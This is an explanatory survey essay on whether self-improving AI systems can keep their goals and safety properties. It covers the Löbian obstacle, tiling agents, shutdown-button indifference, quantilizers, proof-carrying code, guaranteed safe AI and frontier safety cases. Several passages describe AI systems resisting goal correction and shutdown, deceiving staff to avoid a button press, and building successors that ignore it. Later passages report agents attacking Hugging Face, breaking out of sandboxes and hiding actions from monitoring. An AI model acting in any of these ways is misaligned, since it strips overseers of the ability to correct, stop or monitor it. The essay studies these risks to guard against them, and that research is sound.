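A system that preserves its goal perfectly will also preserve any mistake in it. Suppose the clinic's program earns a point for every kept appointment and has learned to split long visits in two, so it earns 20 points a day. The staff notice and want to replace this rule with one that counts patients treated. Under the new rule, the program would stop splitting visits, and patients would keep only 15 appointments a day. Measured by the old rule, the correction loses 5 points a day, or 5,000 over 1,000 working days. A realistic agent therefore has a reason to prevent the correction.

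A realistic agent foresees how modifying itself would change its decisions. This foresight stops it from damaging itself, but also leads it to resist correction. An ignorant agent lacks this foresight, so it doesn't have the same reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They add that if an agent is supposed to revise its utility function as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop these revisions. A designer might avoid this by keeping the utility function fixed and having the agent learn facts about people's wishes, but then the fixed function has to be right.

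In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He thinks such a system would accept a new goal if refusing would be worse by its current goal. If the clinic could credibly threaten to switch its program off, the program would accept the new rule, because it would then get 15 points a day instead of none. But preventing both the shutdown and the rule change would still be worth 20 points, so the threat works only if the program cannot escape it.

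These are predictions about highly rational agents, but a wrong goal can do harm even if the system never resists. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that the true score can fall because the proxy differs from the objective, even if the system's goals never change. The clinic's program, for instance, might get better at finding visits to split.

Corrections can also become less effective even when the system doesn't resist them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that changes which improve a system's performance can erode its ability to learn from later feedback. Ten corrected timetables may be enough to fix the behaviour of a simple planning routine with only a few settings. But if the routine has replaced itself with a huge network, the network could reproduce those ten timetables exactly and still split visits in every other timetable.

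The clinic shouldn't require that the goal never change, because that check would reject the staff's correction along with an accidental switch to counting bookings. The question in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* is whether a revision preserves the authorised goals or changes them only with human authorisation. To answer it, the clinic needs a record of what the staff have approved, stored where the program cannot rewrite it.

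## Why a system struggles to prove its successor trustworthy

A record of what the staff have approved helps only if something checks each new version against it. In a self-improving system, the current version usually does this checking, and it may be less capable than the new one.

### Trusting a way of deciding

Suppose the clinic's program is considering a successor that plans better than it does. If the program could predict and check the timetable the successor would make from each patient list, it could make those timetables itself, and the successor would offer at most an advantage in speed. To gain more than speed, the program has to approve a successor whose decisions it cannot predict. Similarly, a weak chess player can be sure that a strong program will beat her without being able to predict its moves, because she knows how it chooses them.

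Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Vingean principle after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds greater than our own. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain it as requiring a theory of trust between agents to allow for cases where one cannot foresee what the other will do. Trust then has to come from more abstract reasoning about the other agent's properties. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, describe the aim as a system that reasons reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

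The difficulty grows with every generation, because each successor will approve its own successor. The clinic's first program cannot inspect the thousandth version, which doesn't exist yet and may use methods nobody has thought of. It has to rely on an argument that each version approves only good successors. Schmidhuber's claim that one proof covers all later changes depends on such an argument.

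### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show in a small model where the argument breaks down. An agent makes an observation o and has a default action, which might be to do nothing. A component called the suggester, which nobody has to trust, may propose another action a. It must supply a proof, in some formal theory T, that

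EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default)

where EU is expected utility. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the default.

If everything T proves is true, this agent does at least as well as its default, because it takes a different action only when T proves that action is at least as good. This reasoning satisfies the Vingean principle because it doesn't require knowing anything about what the suggester will propose.

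Now suppose the proposed action is to install a successor with the same design, which also uses T. Assume the agent can prove that the successor's default is at least as good as its own. It still has to prove that the successor will do no worse than the successor's default, so it tries to repeat our reasoning inside T:

1. The successor's code shows that it will take either its default or an action with a valid proof in T.
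2. If it takes the default, it does exactly as well as the default.
3. If it takes another action, T proves that this action is at least as good as the default.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so the action is at least as good as the default.

The agent cannot take step 4. We may believe that T is sound, but the agent needs a proof in T of "if T proves φ, then φ", where φ is the claim about the successor's action. By a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove this only if it already proves φ.

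To see why, suppose that T does prove "if T proves φ, then φ". A theory that includes basic arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, and one can construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ". The rest takes four steps:

1. If T proves L, it also proves that it does so, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. From L and "T proves L", it then derives φ.
2. T can formalise step 1, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
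3. Together with the assumption we started from, this yields a proof in T of "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That sentence is L itself. So T proves L and, by step 1, it also proves φ.

Let φ be the statement "the successor will never delete the patient list". T can prove that a proof of φ would be reliable only if it can prove φ itself, and that requires examining the successor in the detail that the clinic hoped to avoid.

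Adding the missing principle to T as an axiom for every φ would make the theory inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, the extended theory would prove every φ, including 0 = 1, so any successor could pass the gate. Without the extra axioms, the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

This obstacle has a different source from the limits that follow from Rice's theorem. A designer can often avoid those limits by choosing programs that are easy to prove things about. Here, the agent cannot prove that a successor is trustworthy even though it has every reason to choose it, because the successor makes decisions exactly as the agent does. The agent can still approve a new sorting routine if it can prove directly what the routine will return. The problem arises only when the agent has to rely on proofs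 that the successor has not yet found.

### Putting a task off forever

An agent that could take step 4 would have a different problem. Suppose the clinic's program has to send a letter to the health authority eventually, but it doesn't matter when. If it doesn't send the letter tonight, an identical program will face the same choice tomorrow. It could reason that tomorrow's program will either send the letter or have a proof that the letter will go out later. Whatever that program proves is true, so the letter will go out in either case, and there is no need to send it tonight. The program reasons the same way every evening, and the letter never goes out.

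Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, and their example is an agent whose goal is to have a button pressed. The paradox arises only if the timing of the press makes no difference to the goal, since otherwise waiting would be worse than acting now. The gate must also approve options that are only as good as the alternative, because waiting is only supposed to be as good as acting now. If the gate required a strict improvement, the program would send the letter only if sending it was the default. If waiting was the default, the program would have to prove that sending the letter tonight was better, and by the same faulty reasoning it is only as good.

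This failure happens because nothing limits how many times the program can postpone the letter. Each evening's decision halts within a moment, so a halting proof for it is easy and a time limit never interrupts it. The series of evenings is meant to be open-ended, since the clinic wants the program to run for years. The clinic could limit the postponements with a counter that allows seven. The number left would be a ranking function, and the letter would go out on the eighth evening at the latest. But someone would have to know in advance which tasks need a counter.

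An agent avoids the paradox if it reasons in ZFC, the set theory usually used to formalize mathematics. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove step 4, so the agent cannot justify waiting and takes its default action. If that action is to send the letter, the agent sends it. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A good solution to the obstacle must let an agent trust its successor enough to build it, but not so much that it leaves all the work to the successor.

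### A different theory for each successor

T cannot prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can, at least one statement at a time. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can take step 4 for a successor that uses T₆, which can do the same for a successor that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, and the argument cannot justify an eighth.

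Starting from a higher number only delays the end of the series. Mathematicians can extend the numbering beyond the whole numbers, which lets the first agent make the series as long as it likes. But any descending series of these numbers still stops, for the same reason that a loop with a ranking function stops. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, which is odd for self-improvement. However, the limit also prevents endless delay, since an agent of this kind can put off the letter at most seven times.

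Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the sequence of theories never runs out. In one, the numbers rise, so an agent that uses T₀ can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₂, and so on. In the simplest version, T₀ could turn its own proofs into proofs in T₁ and so prove its own soundness, which would make it inconsistent. To prevent this, they let Tₙ rely on Tₙ₊₁ only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as standard set theory. T₀ can confirm this condition for any particular n, but it cannot prove it for every n, as it would need to do to prove itself sound.

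The drawback is that T₀ proves a false statement, namely that the condition fails somewhere. Such a failure would mean that standard set theory contains a contradiction, and almost no mathematician thinks it does. So T₀ is consistent but not sound, like the axioms that list a retired doctor as working.

The other construction adds an unspecified whole number k to the theory. As long as k is greater than zero, the agent may rely on its successor's proofs, and if the successor proves that something is safe for k steps, the agent can conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. Seen from outside, k can be as large as we like, but the agent itself can never prove that k is greater than zero. It is also hard to say what k would represent in the agent's model of the world.

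Fallenstein later constructed an infinite series of sound theories, each of which can prove that the next is right about a limited class of statements. These have the form "for every number of steps m, such-and-such holds", where a calculation can settle the claim for any particular m. One example is "for every m, the program does not delete the patient list within m steps", if we can calculate how the program and its surroundings behave. Because the series is infinite, the agent can rewrite itself as often as it likes without having to believe anything false.

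This gives up some of the agent's trust in its successors. "The letter will go out eventually" does not have the required form, because no finite number of evenings without a letter can refute it. A comparison of expected utilities over an endless future doesn't have that form either, so Fallenstein and Soares make later rewards count for less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts half as much as the one before. Everything after step 10 can then add no more than about 0.001 to the total. An agent can therefore express "this action is at least as good" as a series of claims about finite periods, each with an allowance for what might come later. Fallenstein and Soares consider this approach more promising than the descending series, but still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

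### Probabilities in place of proofs

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without proving that they are all correct.

An agent still has trouble assigning probabilities to statements about itself. One example is the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 1", for an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly. If its probability for the sentence is below 1, it knows that the sentence is true and should be certain of it. If its probability is 1, it is certain of a sentence it knows is false.

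Paul Christiano and colleagues avoided this contradiction with the principle of probabilistic reflection. If the agent's probability for a statement lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain of this. It can know its own probabilities to within any margin, but not always exactly. In the example, it gives the sentence a probability of 1 and is certain that this probability is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on, but not that it equals 1.

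Christiano and colleagues showed that a consistent assignment of probabilities can satisfy this principle, but Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox also arises in this system, in almost the same form as in systems that use proofs. The paradox requires only that an agent rely heavily enough on its successor's reasoning, which need not consist of proofs.

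Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable but very slow method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that the reasoner has not yet had time to prove or refute. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market where simple programs trade on whether each statement is true. The method adjusts the prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

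One consequence is a form of self-trust. If the reasoner assumes that after another year of calculation it will give a statement a probability of at least 90%, its present probability under that assumption will also be at least about 90%, because a lasting gap between the two would let a trader profit.

The guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues warn that the early beliefs can be almost anything, and a self-improving system may have to approve its most important changes early on. The result also applies to a reasoner that keeps the same method and has more time to think. Trusting a successor that uses a different method would require a separate argument, as would showing that reliable beliefs lead to good decisions.

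### Agents that see no reason to change

Demski and colleagues also ask when an agent would not want to modify itself, even if it could. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes this research project, also frames the question as when one intelligence can trust another.

An agent can have a reason to modify itself that has nothing to do with Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor will ask the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor will pay the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent would refuse. Before the toss, that agent would therefore rewrite itself, if it could,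 to make sure it would pay.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason. The agent always takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays without needing to rewrite itself. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations together. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how its code works. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision it cannot foresee.

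Another version chooses each response separately. This is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, and it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues prove that this version of the agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they need five assumptions:

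- Each self-modification changes the response to one observation and cannot lead to further self-modifications.
- Forcing a response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as giving that response anyway.
- The agent expects its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best one available.
- Its separate choices don't conflict, as they do with the buttons.
- It knows the rule by which it will decide later, though not what it will decide.

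The last assumption makes the result Vingean. The third assumption almost undoes this, since it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, as Demski and colleagues admit. The first is also severe, because a self-improving system is supposed to make long chains of modifications. Self-improvement is usually meant to produce a better algorithm, but an agent that already finds the best response to everything has little to gain from one. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and say such theorems are far from giving practical advice.

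*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up that apparently has not been peer reviewed, relaxes the third assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is off by at most ε, the agent can overestimate the value of self-modification by at most ε. The follow-up then argues that the average error approaches zero for an agent that learns from experience. This argument still requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices interact or an agent that keeps exploring its environment.

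An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making serious mistakes, for example if it makes one at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If one of those mistakes is to delete its own gate, a low average error does not make the agent safe. Exploration raises the same concern, because some self-modifications cannot be undone.

### Whether real systems meet the obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares apply the obstacle to Gödel machines. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent that by default continues as an identical Gödel machine, so the obstacle affects both sides of the target theorem. The machine cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms would make only good changes, so it may be unable to show that switching is worth much. It also cannot prove that its present axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the present software might accept any rewrite, including,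 by luck, the best one possible. The machine therefore cannot put an upper limit on the value of waiting. In the clinic's example, it could not prove that keeping the present software was worth only 17,700 points.

They show that their own way of justifying a rewrite fails for Gödel machines, but they don't show that such a machine can never prove a target theorem. The machine can still prove a target theorem for a rewrite that adds a point of utility a day and provably leaves every later decision the same. This helps little with a better proof searcher, which is meant to change later decisions by finding rewrites the old one would have missed.

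*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem disappears if an agent may hold beliefs about its logic from outside that logic. Any agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe that they are reliable, and it can extend this belief to anyone else's proofs in the same logic. This lets the agent rely on a successor that uses only the logic. But if the successor must also approve its own successors, it needs the outside belief too. The agent would then have to trust the logic and the belief together, which is a stronger system than the logic it first trusted. If that combined system is a formal theory, Löb's theorem applies to it as well.

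Sceptics object that practical systems don't justify their changes by such proofs. Systems that test their successors, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, never attempt step 4. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post presenting the work, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one critic suggested that its model might be one of 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a self-improving AI. Another would be a chess program that adjusts how it weighs positions according to which games it wins. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to explaining how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which doesn't produce a chess computer but shows an understanding of the problem.

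Even systems with proof gates can often avoid the obstacle by proving something narrower. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), where each level contains the rules for running the level below. A program may change these rules if it supplies a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. Lean, an existing proof checker, checks the proof. One accepted change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that "2 3 4" gives 24, while 1 + 2 is still 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A program can also change the gate's criteria, but only through the gate one level up.

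Each proof in this system is about a particular change, and the trusted core of the checker stays fixed, so no theory has to prove itself sound. But the guarantee is much narrower. Because the rule preserves every existing result, including wrong ones, the clinic could use it to add a new kind of appointment but not to correct a bad timetable. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection, in which systems reason about their own reasoning, among the open questions.

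The sceptics are probably right that the Löbian obstacle will not stop most systems that people build, because it applies only to a system that demands proof of its successor's general reliability, and few do. Dropping that demand removes the obstacle but gives no reason to trust the successor. Fallenstein and Soares expect this problem to reappear in systems without formal proofs.

The clinic's thirty trial evenings, for example, test how well a new routine plans, but not how well it will judge its own replacements. To test that, the clinic would have to show the routine good and bad candidates and see which it accepts. The clinic can do this only with candidates it can already tell apart, whereas the routine will later have to judge more advanced ones.

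## Safety techniques that depend on these guarantees

If the clinic cannot tell how well a new routine will judge its own replacements, the clinic may want other protection, such as a stop button or a limit on how hard the program optimises. But the program can also lose this protection when it replaces itself.

### A stop button that successors ignore

A simple program is easy to stop with a button, but one that plans ahead may work out that it will earn no more points after a shutdown and try to prevent one. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

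*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this idea in a three-step model. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether its programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action a₂. The programmers have written a normal utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a function U_S that rewards shutting down. They want the agent to shut down after a press and to have no reason to prevent or cause one. They also want it to build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise to maximise U_N.

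Suppose the agent simply uses U_N without a press and U_S after one. If a normal day at the clinic is worth 20 points and a proper shutdown is worth 1, a press costs the program 19 points, so it has a reason to deceive the staff. If a shutdown were worth 100 points, the program would have a reason to misbehave until somebody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction, f:

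U = U_N without a press

U = U_S + f(a₁) after a press

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

In the example, f is 20 − 1 = 19, so a day with a press is also worth 20 points. The correction doesn't depend on a₂, so it cannot change what the agent does after a press, which is still to shut down. Soares and colleagues also prove that the agent will not give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press.

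Unfortunately, the correction also compensates the agent for a failed shutdown. Suppose the clinic's program is writing a separate program to send reminders. It could write one that stops when staff press the button, or a slightly simpler one that ignores the button, which would raise the value of a normal day to 20.1 points. After a press, the simpler program would keep sending messages to patients, which U_S rates at −1,000.

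| | Reminders stop | Reminders ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 20 | 20.1 |
| After a press, U_S alone | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 19 | 1,020.1 |
| After a press, with correction | 20 | 20.1 |

The program prefers the reminders that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the gain on a normal day or how bad the failure after someone presses the shutdown button. The same applies when the program rewrites its own code. If both versions of the code did equally well on a normal day, the program would have no preference between them, and its successor might lose the shutdown behaviour by accident.

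Without the correction, the program would have made the safer choice. If the chance of a press is 1%, the reminders that stop are worth 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 1 = 19.81 points, and the others are worth about 9.9. Arbital's *Utility indifference* predicts that an AI with the uncorrected combination would write a shutdown function into its code if it found none there. The correction removes the agent's reason to try to control whether the button is pressed, but it also removes the agent's reason to pass the button on.

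An improvement check would make this worse, because the unstoppable version really is better by the corrected function, and a Gödel machine with that function could find a valid proof in favour of it. The clinic would need a separate check that every successor and subsystem obeys the button. People would have to impose this check from outside, because the agent will not give up any utility to pass it. Watching the program on normal days would not help, since the missing behaviour matters only after someone presses the button.

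Indifference also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10. The correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent now expects 10 points however the coin lands. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead resolve to do something destructive after bad luck, so that the staff press it.

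Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about the button press may fix the coin problem, but the inheritance problem looks harder. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed cannot also work to keep the button functional. Ordering the agent to preserve the button no matter what would also fail, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. A different version by Armstrong avoids the inheritance failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, all these results follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything specific to shutdown.

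### Limits on how hard a system optimises

A maximiser picks the highest-scoring option, even if it scores well only because the scoring rule leaves something out. In its announcement of Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose scoring rule ignores whether it causes a crash. Quantilizers are meant to be a safer alternative to maximisers.

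A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a competent person would take it. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. With q at 1%, the clinic's program could generate 1,000 timetables that its receptionist might have made and choose at random among the ten best.

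This procedure makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected value of any cost that is never negative also rises to at most 1/q times what it was. If one in 100,000 of the receptionist's timetables would be a disaster, the quantilizer has at most a one in 1,000 chance of picking a disastrous one. A maximiser would pick a disastrous timetable every time if it had the highest score.

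But the bound applies to a single decision. Over 1,000 nights, the permitted probabilities add up to 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The clinic could use a larger q, but the timetables would then be closer to the receptionist's average.

The bound holds for any scoring rule. The clinic could therefore let the program rewrite its scoring rule any number of times without a goal-preservation check on the scores, provided that the rule only ranks the options and that q, the base distribution and the code that draws from it stay fixed. However, the limit must survive every change, and an improvement check tends to remove it. If timetables from the top 1% average 18 points and the best one scores 20, a successor that always takes the best one will pass the improvement check.

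The quantilizer might also choose to install a maximiser. This would be rare if the base distribution came from a receptionist who hardly ever installs software. But if the options are candidate programs and one in ten is an unrestricted maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 1% could choose a maximiser every time without exceeding the bound.

Other designs limit effort or impact, for example by letting a program stop searching once a timetable reaches 15 points, or by subtracting points for side effects. Armstrong argued in 2011 that an agent whose goal is only a good enough result has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser would reach the target too. Building a helper program without these limits may even be the easiest way to reach it. A penalty for side effects can discourage this only if it counts the helper's future actions, which the agent must then predict. A cap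 outside the program, such as a mail server that sends at most 100 reminders a day, still applies however the program rewrites itself, but it limits only the reminders.

### Code that arrives with its own proof

A proof gate needs someone to find the proofs. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula gave this job to the program's supplier. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's software uses the program's instructions to calculate a formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. It then checks that the supplier's proof is a valid proof of this formula.

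Suppose the clinic's policy lets a planning routine write only to memory cells 1,000 to 1,999, which hold the timetable. The routine contains a loop that writes to cell 1,000 + i as i runs from 0 to 499. The formula requires 1,000 + i to lie between 1,000 and 1,999 for each i, which is easy to prove. If someone changes 499 to 4,999, the clinic's software calculates a different formula. The old proof does not prove the new formula, and no valid proof exists because the new formula is false. If a change leaves the proof valid, the program still obeys the policy.

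The supplier therefore does the work that the Linux kernel's verifier must do itself. Necula and Peter Lee tried the method on programs that filter network traffic, one of the main uses of eBPF.

In a self-improving system, the current version could act as the supplier of its successor, as long as it could not alter the policy, the formula calculator or the checker. The policy would also have to forbid the routine from overwriting its own instructions in memory, because the proof covers only the instructions that the clinic received. If a change bypasses the checker, the guarantee is lost, but the clinic can at least see that the proof is missing.

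The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise here, as in Amin's tower of interpreters, but the guarantee is narrow. A policy can cover memory and, in later work by Necula and Lee, the use of resources such as computing time. A routine can obey such a policy and still book every unreliable patient three times.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A computer's memory follows exact rules that people wrote down when they designed it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a similar arrangement for harm in the outside world, where nobody has such a list. It has three components:

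- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit

Suppose the clinic's specification is that no patient waits longer than two hours, and its world model allows each visit to take from 10 to 40 minutes. If a timetable never puts more than three patients ahead of anyone, the longest possible wait is 3 × 40 = 120 minutes, so the verifier can certify the timetable without predicting how long any particular visit will take.

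But if an emergency makes one visit last 90 minutes, a patient may wait 170 minutes despite a valid certificate. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this kind of gap prevents formal verification from achieving its larger aims. Proofs are about symbols, and a strong guarantee about the world would require a far more detailed model than science can offer and measurements that nobody can take. Proving that a new molecule will not harm anyone, for example, would require a very detailed model of the human body. The specification is a separate difficulty because nobody has a formal definition of harm, and a rule about waiting times does not exclude split visits.

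Supporters of the approach reply that the model can be inexact as long as it is cautious. If the clinic allows for visits of up to 90 minutes, its certificates will also cover the emergency, although it can then put only one patient ahead of anyone. Supporters also propose comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a simpler backup as soon as the two differ. They would start in areas such as power grids, where engineers already have good models.

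These replies are convincing for the clinic, where staff notice a long visit straight away and can go back to planning by hand. They are much weaker where a disaster could be the first sign that the model is wrong. A powerful optimiser also makes errors in the model more dangerous. If it searches for the highest-scoring plan that the verifier will accept, it will tend to find plans that look safe only because the model leaves something out.

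Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to test the approach, with Dalrymple as its director. It aims to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI control something important only within certified limits. The programme has funded research on languages for writing world models and specifications, and on tools for producing proofs. It does not seem to have deployed a complete gatekeeper in a real service yet.

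After a self-modification, the old certificate no longer applies to the new controller. Instead of certifying every controller, the clinic could certify a filter that checks each action, much like the judge function that Melo and colleagues propose, and let the controller behind it change freely. But the program must not be able to rewrite the world model, because a successor whose model assumed that visits never take longer than 20 minutes could get certificates much more easily.

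### Safety cases for training runs

Companies that train the most capable AI systems have no certificates of this kind. Some have begun to write safety cases instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case can include a formal proof, but it can also rely on tests, records and expert judgement.

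*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four categories of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing one, that control measures would stop it, that it can be trusted even though it is capable, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Self-improvement undermines the argument from inability most directly, because its purpose is to make the system more capable.

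In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case. It doubts that such a case can easily match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An RL run also changes a model's weights many times, so the case has to cover models that do not yet exist when the developers write it.

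The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that ask developers to review training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in their test environments. Developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking a run. They should use checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) to attack their own sandboxes (sealed environments for running models). A live monitor should pause a run before harm occurs. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning (RL) training, not the use of the finished model.

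The claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend, rests entirely on tests and observation. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training it therefore depends heavily on containment, with no live internet access, and tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

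A failed attempt to break out does not prove that there is no way out. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the attacking agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. These tests were worth doing, but a later model may be able to find flaws that today's models miss.

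A developer could try to prove some other parts of a safety case. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and agents' records should go into storage that nobody can overwrite. Formal methods can handle both requirements because they concern ordinary software. But in September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error, which a proof about the intended configuration would not have prevented.

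OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

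All four are empirical, and they are not independent. If a model could hide its reasoning, finding no attempts during internal use would be weak evidence that there were none. A single change in the model, such as getting better at recognizing tests, could weaken several parts of the case at once.

Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's guidelines a large improvement on present practice, but in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. One of his worries is that the guidelines rely on enumerating risks, and a list does not cover a risk that nobody thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. This makes sense for a system that keeps changing, because the attempt is evidence about what the model is trying to do, and the next version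 may succeed.

### Losing protection at once or by degrees

A safety case can still hold in a weaker form after an unverified change. Tests on an earlier checkpoint are some evidence about the new one, though nobody can say exactly how much. The other techniques are meant to guarantee an exact property of a particular design, and a single change can remove that property completely, even if the new version performs just as well in ordinary use.

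| Technique | What has to hold after each change | Effect of an unverified change |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Every successor and subsystem obeys the button | Can fail completely, with no sign of it before a press |
| Quantilizer | q, the base distribution and the sampling code stay fixed | Fails if the change removes the limit, but survives a new scoring rule |
| Proof-carrying code | The new code has its own proof, and the checker is out of its reach | Fails for the new code, but the missing proof is easy to notice |
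| Guaranteed safe AI | The new controller has a certificate, or a certified filter checks its actions | Fails without the filter |
| Safety case | Developers repeat the tests behind each important claim | Weakens by an unknown amount |

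## Self-improvement judged by tests

Most self-improving systems keep a change because the new version did well when it ran, and have neither a certificate nor a safety case. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, who had tried to turn the Gödel machine into working software, helped design an early system of this kind.

### Keeping what has worked so far

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a control system that starts from a small "seed" of code and builds the rest from experience. Its knowledge consists of many small models, each linking two patterns. When the first pattern appears, the model predicts the second. If the second is a goal, AERA can try to reach it by bringing about the first. In the clinic, one model might predict that patients who get a reminder the day before will turn up. AERA compares each prediction with what happens, runs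 reliable models more often and eventually discards the others.

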